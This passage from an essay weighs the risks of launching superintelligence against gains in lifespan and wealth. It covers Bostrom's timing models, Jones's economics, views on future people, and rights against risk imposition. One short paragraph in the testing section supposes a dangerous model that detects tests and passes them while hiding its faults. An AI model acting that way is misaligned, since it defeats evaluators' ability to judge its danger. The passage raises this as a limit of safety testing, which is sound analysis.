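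The timing model, however, makes waiting look better than it should. It treats the launch as a gamble but averages out ordinary deaths before adjusting for risk aversion. A 22% chance of dying during the wait therefore counts as a somewhat shorter life, though a cautious person would see it as another gamble.

### Testing and other medicine

In a later version of the model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under these assumptions, the best course is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow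 to berth." This advice depends on people being able to pause at the right moment, and a badly managed pause creates dangers of its own.

He also allows for safety tests. The developer does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help, because the developer can launch earlier after a series of passes and hold back after failures.

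But a dangerous model that detects when it is being tested would pass repeatedly, and the developer would launch early when it should wait. The same problem could weaken the burst of safety progress, because researchers may learn less from a system that hides its faults.

Medical progress without superintelligence favors waiting much longer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Bostrom works through a case where mortality falls sharply before the launch, but he doesn't estimate its probability. This is a serious gap because the argument for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only treatment likely to arrive in time. More limited AI that speeds up research on aging might deliver much of the benefit at far less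 risk.

### Whether wealth would be worth the risk

Most of the gain in these calculations comes from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models the same problem economically and finds that the result depends heavily on whether AI makes people live longer or only makes them richer.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. In the model, society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

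How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under a common assumption called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then reaches ten only after 40 years. By that time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, at a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having run a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the target ratio is only five. Americans are already past it, so they should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

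Jones and Bostrom both use γ for curvature, but Jones's γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year of life, while Bostrom's describes how quickly extra years lose value.

The second model is closer to the launch example, because the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people can expect to live 100 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for three possible benefits.

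| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% because, at a curvature of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and an American with average consumption is already six-sevenths of the way there. Infinite consumption would supply the last seventh, about 14%, but ordinary growth would provide roughly half of that anyway, which leaves about 7%.

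Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones explains that lower mortality and the risk of extinction are "in the same units," because both change a person's chance of being alive. At a curvature of 2 or 3, the launch at 10% is therefore a bad bet if superintelligence only makes people rich, but a good one if it also doubles their lifespans. Any case for taking a large risk thus depends on medical gains that nobody has yet demonstrated.

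Unlike Bostrom, Jones includes people born later in his total. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% when AI also halves mortality, because every later generation would live longer too. He acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree.

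Models like these are also easy to get wrong. A 2024 post by Houlden, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends Jones's work, partly to find when a pause is best. The post now includes a correction explaining that a coding error had left out some cases where pausing was best.

### Objections to maximizing years of life

Under the simplest assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. Bostrom added the later models because those assumptions leave out so much. Some readers took the 97% as a risk he would accept, but he has replied that he did not mean it that way.

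The objection still applies in a different form, because launching at high risk is also optimal in some cases under the later models. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 10% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as the certain death of 800 million people in exchange for long lives for the rest. Almost nobody would approve of deliberately killing 800 million people for that purpose. Bostrom has answered that holding a lottery and killing the losers may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. This reply is fair, but it relies on a moral difference that expected years of life cannot measure.

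Many people also want their descendants to flourish and humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom concludes that the wish to protect relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want haste for their grandparents' sake. Häggström objects that this covers only relatives and friends who are alive today. He also cares about future generations, and no version of the model includes that concern. This is a problem even on the person-affecting view, since he is one of the existing people whose interests are supposed to count.

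How much such a wish matters depends on its strength. Suppose someone considers the end of humanity, apart from their own death, as bad as losing Y years of their own life. In the launch example, launching now gains about 183 expected years compared with waiting but adds eight percentage points of extinction risk, so waiting is better if Y is above 183/0.08, or about 2,300 years. That is a strong preference, though some people give up their lives for a country or cause they expect to outlast them. With the actual death rate, waiting is slightly better even without this preference.

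A related worry is that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling. Suppose people in 1800 had 30 years left on average and could choose a gamble with a 10% chance of living 1,400 years and a 90% chance of extinction. Taking it would have raised their expected years from 30 to 140, but we would probably never have been born. Bostrom has said that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, and that he wanted to work out what one plausible part of morality implies.

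Häggström also doubts that people want the bet. He cites no survey, but he expects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Taken at face value, refusing a 1% risk would mean valuing 1,400 years of healthy life at most about 1% more than 40 years. Few people can really think that, so they probably doubt the offer or care about something besides their own lifespan, such as everyone else who would die. Häggström warns that overriding their answer because they are confused about their own interests would be paternalism, and that a 95% chance of killing everyone is a large risk to impose on those grounds.

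The evidence on whether people want much longer lives is thin. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time. This counts against the idea that old people have had enough of life, but it also suggests that people strongly value the time they already have, which may be why they dislike risking it.

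The model also has only two outcomes, a good long life or death. A superintelligence could instead leave people alive under permanent oppression, perhaps because a small group controlled it. If 1,400 years of such a life were as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, each percentage point of risk of that outcome would reduce the expected benefit twice as much as a percentage point of risk of death. The benefits of success might also not reach everyone. If only a tenth of people ever got the treatments, launching at a 10% risk would still raise the average expected life from 40 years to about 158, but the expected life of the other nine-tenths would fall from 40 years to 36.

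If the medical hopes are sound and the risk is around 10%, the calculation can show that never launching would be a large loss for people now alive. That conclusion holds across most of the assumptions about discounting and risk aversion. The calculation is much less informative about when to launch, because correcting the death rate is enough to change the answer. It also doesn't address consent, as Häggström complained. Bostrom has said that the surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can inform a choice no matter who ought to make it.

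Counting only people now alive can also support spending much more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the risk from AI would be worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations were given no weight.

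## When the benefit goes to people not yet born

The calculations about longer lives mostly counted people alive today. But someone might also gamble with everyone's lives for the sake of people who will live centuries from now. Consider an invented choice between two policies for developing AI:

- The cautious policy carries a 5% risk of extinction. If humanity survives, it gets a future worth 10.
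- The bold policy carries a 15% risk of extinction. If humanity survives, it has a 30% chance of a future worth 100, and otherwise gets one worth 10.

The units are arbitrary and measure all the good in the future minus all the bad, no matter who lives in it. Extinction counts as zero. The expected value of the cautious policy is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. Under the bold policy, survival is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10, or 37 on average, so the expected value is 0.85 × 37, or about 31.5.

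The bold policy looks more than three times as good, although it adds 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. It still looks better until its extinction risk reaches 1 − 9.5/37, or about 74%. The result also doesn't depend much on the 30% chance of winning the prize. With a prize of 100, a 1.3% chance would be enough.

The people at risk may get nothing in return. Someone with 40 years left can expect to live 38 of them under the cautious policy and 34 under the bold one, unless the great future arrives soon enough for them to share in it. This is the main difference from the launch example, where the people who might die are also the ones who might live to 1,400.

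### Why a better future might be worth so much

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. One is to make it more likely that humanity survives this century without permanently losing control of its future. The other is to make the future better if humanity does survive. He thinks people who worry about the long run have neglected the second.

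MacAskill's main argument is that the future has a lot of room for improvement. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future it gets if it survives will be 10% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as feasible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, though he thinks it is probably harder to improve the future than to protect it.

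MacAskill is comparing two kinds of useful work and doesn't conclude that we should gamble with survival, although someone could easily use the same numbers to argue for it. Doubling the quality of the future to 20% would make up for halving the chance of survival to 40%. He says that good consequences don't justify every means of reaching them, and that special obligations to people now alive generally favor working on survival. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and would rather aim for a society that can find its way to a good one. He suggests that the risk of extinction would be very low in such a society.

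He observes that most people care much more about avoiding a catastrophe in the near future than about how well the distant future goes. This gives someone choosing a career a reason to work on the neglected problem. But it also counts against adopting the bold policy on everyone's behalf, because it is evidence that most of the people exposed to the risk would refuse.

The value of 100 also needs a defense, and greater wealth probably couldn't provide one, because extra consumption matters less and less to people who already have plenty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides whether to adopt transformative AI when the risk of extinction rises with consumption. If extra consumption loses value quickly, the planner essentially never adopts the AI. The choice becomes difficult only when the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly that value falls, is about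 one or below. This agrees with Jones's results for AI that only makes people richer.

A future ten times as good would therefore need much longer lives, new kinds of goods, or far more people. Writers on extinction usually appeal to the number of people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports an early calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, with lifespans of 100 years. Later estimates that include digital people in computer simulations reach 10<sup>58</sup>.

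But if a large enough population can make a future valuable by itself, that future might not be one anybody would choose. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia if it had enough people whose lives were slightly better than nothing. Anyone who supports the bold policy for the sake of a future worth 100 should therefore say what kind of future that is.

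### When caution only delays the prize

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the same impersonal view and reaches a cautious conclusion. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happily across the reachable universe. Each year of delay prevents some of those lives, a loss Bostrom considers extremely large. He nevertheless argues that a utilitarian should care most about the probability that humanity gets there eventually, and less about how soon.

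He reaches this conclusion because any realistic delay is tiny compared with the length of the future. Suppose humanity could flourish at a steady level for a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that value, while each percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. In the launch example, waiting ten years reduces the risk from 10% to 2%. On these assumptions, it would be worth waiting up to about 80 million years for the same reduction.

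Bostrom's 2026 timing model often supports much shorter waits than the impersonal view does, because it counts only people now alive, most of whom would die during a long delay. On the impersonal view, other people would take their place, so a delay does very little harm. Someone who wants to launch quickly to save today's old and sick therefore can't also appeal to the trillions who might live later, because waiting is better for those future people.

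The impersonal view nevertheless favors the bold policy in the invented example. An option's expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of the future survivors get. Waiting alone hardly changes the value of that future, so the safer option has the higher expected value. But the cautious policy in the example cuts the future's value from 37 to 10, which lowers expected value much more than the bold policy's extra extinction risk does.

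The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether caution gives up the chance of a great future. If the cautious policy only postponed that future and kept the 30% chance of reaching it, its expected value would be 0.95 × 37, or about 35, which is higher than the bold policy's. It would still be higher if the cautious policy's chance of reaching the great future fell to 26%.

Caution could conceivably do more damage than that. MacAskill argues that choices made soon could shape the future for a very long time. A cautious policy might, for instance, give one government permanent control over AI, and that government might never let anything better develop. But a rushed launch could also put the wrong people in permanent control, or cause extinction, which is at least as permanent. Someone who defends boldness has to show that an opportunity is about to disappear for good, which is much harder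 than showing that the future could be wonderful.

### People who would never exist

On the person-affecting view, the bold policy risks the lives of eight billion people for a benefit that nobody would miss. If humanity chooses caution, the people who would have lived in the great future never exist, so they can't suffer from its absence.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns develops this objection in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. Her argument relies on contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. People who are never created bear no burden, so they have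 no grounds for rejecting such a principle.

Torres calls positions like this equivalence views, because they treat extinction as equivalent in badness to the process of dying out. Further-loss views hold that the absence of people afterwards is also bad. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who think that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". On an equivalence view, the bold policy has no benefit to weigh against its 800 million extra expected deaths unless people now alive share in that benefit.

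Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem* further complicates the position of future people. Who is born depends on who meets whom, when they conceive, and many other details. A policy that transformed the world would change these details for nearly everyone, so within a few generations each policy would produce entirely different people. Suppose humanity chooses caution, and a woman living in 2400 learns that the world might have been ten times better. She can't complain that she missed out, because other people would have been born in that world instead of her. As long as her life is worth living, the cautious policy was not worse for her.

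The reasoning that seems to settle the matter in favor of caution also excuses policies that look plainly wrong. Suppose a government uses up its country's soil and water for a few decades of luxury. People living there 300 years later have hard lives that are still worth living, and none of them would have existed if the government had been careful. Most people think the government acted badly, but on the person-affecting view it did not wrong those later people.

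Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, offer a way to give possible people some weight. They build on Parfit's argument, in his last paper, that existing can be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing. They point out that a child born into a life of unrelieved agony surely has a complaint against whoever knowingly created it. If a bad life can give someone a complaint about being created, it is hard to see why a good life could never count in favor of creating someone.

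Finneron-Burns had already argued that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything anyone does would wrong somebody, since every ordinary choice prevents some people from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to exist could be weaker than the claims of people who exist anyway. This would make ordinary life permissible again, but it wouldn't by itself protect the living from the bold policy, because enough weak claims could outweigh strong ones unless there is some limit on adding them up. If each of Sagan's 500 trillion people had a claim only a thousandth as strong as a living person's, their claims would together equal those of 500 billion living people.

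### How strong the complaints of future people would be

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Emma Curran sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people can complain just as we can. She argues that their complaints would still usually be weak, because nothing we do now changes any one future person's prospects by much.

In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk, but giving it to everyone would use up the money needed to save Arthur, who already has the disease and would almost certainly recover with treatment. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But if each person's complaint must be weighed separately, Arthur's near-certain death outweighs anyone else's 0.005% risk.

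Someone might answer on behalf of the 5,000 people who would die without the pill, even though nobody knows who they are. Curran replies that there is no such group when the risk is extinction, because an asteroid either hits or misses, and a superintelligence either kills everyone or doesn't. If her example worked the same way, either all 100 million people would die or none would. Each person could still complain of death, but the complaint would be discounted by 99.995%, the probability that nobody dies.

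Curran discusses an awkward consequence of her argument. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million people, and the government can either protect the city or save one dying patient. Her reasoning seems to favor the patient, but most people would want the government to protect the city. She answers that a whole program of disaster protection can be expected to save lives eventually, because some of the disasters will happen and the protection works. She doubts that we could be similarly confident in a program to prevent extinction in the far future.

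Curran's argument doesn't defeat the bold policy as the example describes it. The policy gives a 0.85 × 0.3, or about 26%, chance of the great future. Someone who would exist either way, and who could have had a 26% chance of a life ten times as good, would have a serious complaint against caution. To dismiss it, an opponent has to rely on the fact that such a person would probably never have existed under the cautious policy. Her argument works better against a real company, since nobody has shown that any single decision about AI raises the chance of a wonderful future by anything like 26 percentage points.

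### Tiny chances of vast value

If there is no limit to how much a future can be worth, very small chances of a great one can dominate the expected value. If the great future in the example were worth a million instead of 100, the bold policy would need only about a one in 850,000 chance of reaching it. If a future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> lives, raising its chance by one in a trillion trillion trillion would add more expected lives than saving the present population a trillion times over.

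The standard illustration is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous benefit in return. You don't believe him, but he can always promise more. If the promised benefit grows faster than your doubts, maximizing expected value eventually means handing over the wallet.

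This problem affects arguments for caution as well as for boldness. If a one in a trillion chance of securing a vast future outweighs everything else, so does a one in a trillion reduction in extinction risk. A government that reasoned this way could let any number of living people starve to pay for slightly better asteroid detection.

Each of the usual remedies has a drawback. One is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then a company could divide a 1% risk of extinction into slightly more than 10,000 steps and ignore every one of them. Another is to cap how valuable a future can be. This keeps huge promised benefits from outweighing everything else, but a billion extra good lives would then add almost nothing to a world already near the cap.

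A third remedy is to give more weight to bad outcomes. Andreas Mogensen discusses one version, risk-weighted expected value, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. In a simple form, you multiply each additional gain by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. The cautious policy has a 95% chance of yielding 10, which counts as about 90%, so it scores 9.0. The bold policy has an 85% chance of yielding at least 10 and a 25.5% chance of yielding another 90. These chances count as about 72% and 6.5%, so it scores 13.1 and still wins. Cubing the chances instead gives scores of 8.6 and 7.6, so the cautious policy wins. A fairly strong aversion to risk can therefore reverse the result, but a moderate one does not.

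These remedies matter less if the chance of the prize really is 30%, since that is not tiny, but the 30% comes from an invented example. In a real case, someone would have to estimate the chance that an unprecedented technology leads to a civilization better than any before it. If the prize is large enough, almost any guess above zero will favor the gamble, so the calculation offers little protection against a careless guess.

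### Whether such reasons can justify killing

Johann Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, much as a great work of art is. This version of the impersonal view gives us a reason to keep humanity going without giving us a reason to create as many happy people as possible.

Frick's view counts in favor of caution, because humanity survives in both the ordinary future and the great one. But the bold policy is ahead by about 22 and carries ten percentage points more risk, so to change the result, survival itself would have to be worth about 220, more than twice as much as everything else in the great future.

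In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against giving humanity's existence a value of its own. He imagines a series of futures. In the first, every life is slightly worse than nothing. In each later one, one more life is slightly worth living, until all of them are. If humanity's existence has value of its own, then some future in the middle, with more bad lives than good ones, is better than extinction. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks defenders could avoid it only with arbitrary rules about when the extra value counts. His objection is a good reason not to give humanity's existence a very large value, but a modest one seems less absurd than he suggests, since many people would prefer a slightly unhappy century to extinction.

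Even if future lives have impersonal value, it doesn't follow that anyone may kill to create them. Suppose a couple could have a happy child only by killing their neighbor. The child's life might be longer and better than the rest of the neighbor's, and the world might be better overall with the child in it. But the neighbor still has a claim not to be killed, while the child, who doesn't exist, has at most a weak claim to be created.

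A supporter of the bold policy can reply that it risks lives instead of deliberately taking them, and that trillions of good lives are a much stronger reason than one. The second point is reasonable, since most people think we should make some sacrifices so that humanity can continue, such as paying for asteroid defenses that will mainly protect people born much later. But few supporters would accept everything that follows from counting lives alone. Imagine a third policy that has the cautious policy's 5% extinction risk and the bold policy's chance of a great future, but requires deliberately killing 800 million people. If those deaths subtract little from a future containing trillions of lives, this policy is worth about 35 and ranks above the bold one. Anyone who rejects it must think that something besides the total matters.

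The impersonal case for caution doesn't require killing anyone. People would also die waiting for the benefit, but of age, disease and accidents, whereas people who died in a failed launch would die because somebody launched. If that difference matters morally, the unborn give us a better reason to protect living people than to risk their lives.

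## Whether people have a right not to be endangered

Almost everyone accepts that people have a right not to be killed, but it is less clear that they have a right not to be exposed to a risk of being killed. In the launch example, launching now has a 90% chance of killing nobody. Anyone who complains afterwards will have survived and can expect to live another 1,400 years, so the actor can question whether the risk harmed them.

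Philosophers study this problem through cases of *pure risk*, in which the harm never happens and the person endangered never learns of the danger. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) describes a woman who enters her housemate's room at night, points a revolver at her while she sleeps and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate sleeps on. Nearly everyone agrees that the woman did something seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about why.

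### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

One answer is that the risk itself harmed the sleeper. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one makes them worse off even if the risked injury never happens. Bowen points out that this would be convenient if true, because moral and legal theories already rely heavily on harm. Many hold that a right is stronger the more harm its holder would suffer if someone violated it. If risk is a harm, the sleeper's right not to be a target in a game of roulette needs no further explanation.

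Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines Beth aiming a gun at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. The gun will fire if a lottery machine draws ball 13 out of twenty. Suppose someone could predict with certainty that ball 13 won't come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, but if the 5% risk were itself a harm, removing it would be worth something. Someone might reply that nobody can make such predictions, and that our ignorance is what makes the risk harmful. Rowe answers that the risk then exists only in people's minds, and a belief in Beth's head can't damage Adam's interests. This seems right, and if it is, the survivors of a successful launch can't complain that the risk harmed them.

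The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that risk takes away safe options. A trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it, and he thinks a drunk driver limits people nearby in the same way. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's book for the online legal journal Jotwell, replies with the case of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, but it makes none of the patient's options more dangerous than the others. He still has a serious complaint. A launch would be like the sponge, because nobody could escape the danger by moving house or changing jobs, and it would be strange if that made the launch less objectionable.

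Placani (2017) defends a narrower version of the harm view in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*. She argues that someone who imposes a risk in order to hurt another person denies that person's moral status, and so wrongs them and damages their interest in dignity. Her argument covers only people who want the harm to happen. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more exciting. Martin raises the risk on purpose, but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. AI developers don't want anyone to get hurt either, so Placani's argument doesn't apply to them.

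Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, concludes that risk is harmful only through its effects, such as distress. On this view, the harm of risk explains why imposing it is wrong in only a narrow range of cases. Some people are already distressed about AI and may have a complaint of this kind. But if distress were the whole problem, an actor could avoid wronging anyone by launching in secret, and secrecy surely makes a launch worse.

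Others deny that risk is ever a harm. According to Placani, the legal theorist Stephen Perry allows that imposing a risk might still be a wrong, while Heidi Hurd rejects even that, arguing that it is circular to explain a wrongful risk as the risk of a wrong. On a view like Hurd's, the roulette player may be a terrible person, but she did not wrong her housemate, because the gun didn't fire. Similarly, the actor behind a launch would wrong either everyone or no one, and nobody could know which until it was too late to stop the launch.

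The most plausible answer is that a risk can wrong people without harming them. Rowe, who rejects the harm view, still thinks that Beth wrongs Adam, because she acts as if his life were hers to gamble with. On one account he mentions, we wrong people when we fail to treat them as owed a justification. This explains why the sleeper has a complaint even though she lost nothing, why keeping the risk secret makes it worse, and why a successful launch wouldn't settle whether the actor had treated people properly. Rowe adds that the wrong is less serious because the risk is not also a harm. Most survivors of a successful launch would probably agree, but the actor has to decide before anyone knows whether there will be survivors.

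### A right against all risk would forbid driving

If people have a right not to be put at risk, it can't cover every risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that he is allowed to drive in your town, although this raises the chance that he will kill you. If everyone could veto such risks, you could stop him driving, he could stop you heating your house with coal, and society could not function. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines this as a practical challenge to anyone who believes in such a right.

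In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker uses the same fact to defend building superintelligence. He argues that opponents who appeal to rights are hypocrites, because they risk other people's lives whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. He adds that once they argue about which numbers are acceptable, they have accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. The first point shows that a right against risk must have exceptions. But allowing exceptions doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism, just as someone who thinks it is fine to break a lunch appointment to take a child to hospital can still believe that promises matter.

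Driving is also a poor model for a launch because the risks of driving average out. Hansson imagines a region where 400 people a year would die on the roads if seat belts were optional and 300 if they were compulsory. Because there are so many journeys, whoever makes belts compulsory can be fairly confident of saving about 100 lives a year. He notes that the risk of a nuclear war can't average out in this way, however many other decisions we group it with. The same is true of a launch, which has 800 million expected deaths but would actually kill either no one or eight billion people.

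### Setting a limit on the risk

An obvious solution is to limit the right to risks above a certain probability. The philosopher James Lenman, quoted in Burri's *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (2022), compares two hobbies. McTweedle goes for a drive in the country, which imposes a one in a million risk of death on the locals. Lenman's narrator sets off small explosions in his kitchen, which imposes a one in ten risk on his neighbors. Both men are as careful as they can be and enjoy themselves equally, but only the drive is permissible.

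Launching now would impose a 10% risk of death on everyone in the world. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for when a risk of death is small enough to ignore are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A 10% risk is 1,000 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and the 2% risk that would remain after waiting ten years is 200 times as high.

These limits describe what people tend to accept but do not explain where the line should go. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a theory of rights provides no way to draw it. If stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to see why imposing a small probability of serious harm would not. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* also raises the problem that a fixed limit ignores what people gain from the risk. Lenman's narrator gets only an afternoon's pleasure from his explosions,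 and his neighbors get nothing, while a successful launch would give everyone centuries of life.

Ignoring the gain could mean that most people now alive never receive it. Suppose the risk of a launch starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The risk would take about 66 years to fall below 1 in 10,000, and by then most people now alive would be dead. A limit designed for factory chemicals may be too strict for a treatment that everyone exposed would receive. This is a reason to look for a better account of the exceptions, but it doesn't show that a 10% risk is acceptable.

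Burri also doubts that people can know the risks they personally impose. Suppose a country's dog owners walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and the dogs cause 365 serious accidents. The average risk is one in a million per hour, but the owner of a particular pit bull knows that his dog and neighborhood aren't average. The developer of the first superintelligence would find the risk much harder to estimate, because there would be no earlier launches to average.

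### Paying for the risk

Nozick's own approach, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), relies partly on compensation. He thinks of rights as boundaries around a person and considers when others may cross those boundaries, or risk crossing them, if they pay. They might pay only the people they injure, or everyone they expose to the risk.

Paying only the victims works for a dented car, but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

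Paying everyone in advance at least makes sense, but no actor could afford it. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which implies at least $1 million for a 10% risk. For eight billion people that comes to $8 quadrillion, about 70 times what the world produces in a year. His figure reflects American incomes and would be lower for most people, but even a tenth of the total would be about seven years of world output.

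The actor could reply that the launch compensates people with extra years of life. On the assumptions of the launch example, most people would gain much more from a 90% chance of living another 1,400 years than they would lose from the 10% risk, so the launch improves their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. This is a better argument than a promise of money. But Nozick objected that if people may cross boundaries whenever they provide enough compensation, the person crossing sets the terms alone. People who could refuse might have held out for better terms, such as several more years of safety research or a share of the company's profits.

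David McCarthy accepts a right against risk but allows people to infringe it when they have a good enough justification. On his view, a careful driver permissibly infringes the rights of the pedestrians she passes, and may owe them something even if she hits nobody. Rowe notes that McCarthy questions the common view that only those who suffer harm can be owed compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend McCarthy's suggestion that our compensation practices reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risks.

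McCarthy's approach fits ordinary life well, and it would make a developer answerable for the danger before any disaster. But it doesn't identify which justifications are good enough. Someone who imposes a one in a million risk infringes a right, but needs only a modest reason, such as wanting to visit a friend. Imposing a 10% risk of killing everyone requires an extraordinary reason, and the approach doesn't settle whether ending most disease and aging would qualify.

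### Sharing risks fairly

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions and asks when it can be overridden. The simplest rule, allowing a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it, would let a factory endanger its neighbors for the profit of people who live elsewhere. Requiring that each exposed person gain more than they risk would be too strict, because it would forbid a stranger from driving across Stockholm, which puts Hansson at some risk without benefiting him.

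His solution is to judge the practice as a whole. Other people's driving endangers him, but he may endanger them in the same way, and everyone is better off with cars than without them. The risks people exchange can also differ. You might live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes something you do use. The social system of risk-taking must work to each person's advantage.

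Even this would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that those who bear its risks get a fair share of its benefits. He also holds that whoever imposes a risk must give sufficient reasons for accepting that a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith, is exposed to it, and not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

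The launch example does surprisingly well on part of this standard. Everyone faces the same 10% risk, and if the treatments reach everyone, each person stands to gain far more than they would from never launching. The launch could even pass the rule requiring a greater benefit for each person exposed, which Hansson rejects as too strict for driving.

But the example assumes that everyone gets the treatments. In reality, someone would have to guarantee this, and no system exists to do so. A company that owned a superintelligence could sell the treatments at any price or withhold them, and most of the people exposed would have no legal claim to any benefit. Anyone left untreated would have borne the risk without the benefit, which is the exploitation Hansson wants to rule out. The company would first have to show Ms. Smith an arrangement that guaranteed her a fair share of the benefit, not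 just some share.

An AI launch also lacks the reciprocity that makes driving acceptable. Each driver gives others the same permission she takes for herself, and the town is still fairly safe. If every AI company were allowed to impose a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk could soon become overwhelming. So not every company can have this permission, and any company that gets it has a power over everyone else that nobody has over it in return.

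Oberdiek argues that even people who don't take part in a risky practice can benefit from reciprocity. Amish farmers who reject cars still have to put up with traffic, but in his view they benefit from being able to impose similar risks in other ways. Simons worries that this again weighs one person's losses against another's gains, which Oberdiek wanted to avoid. Even if the argument works for traffic, it does not help justify a launch, because ordinary people have no activities of their own that risk killing everybody.

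### Losses that nobody can repair

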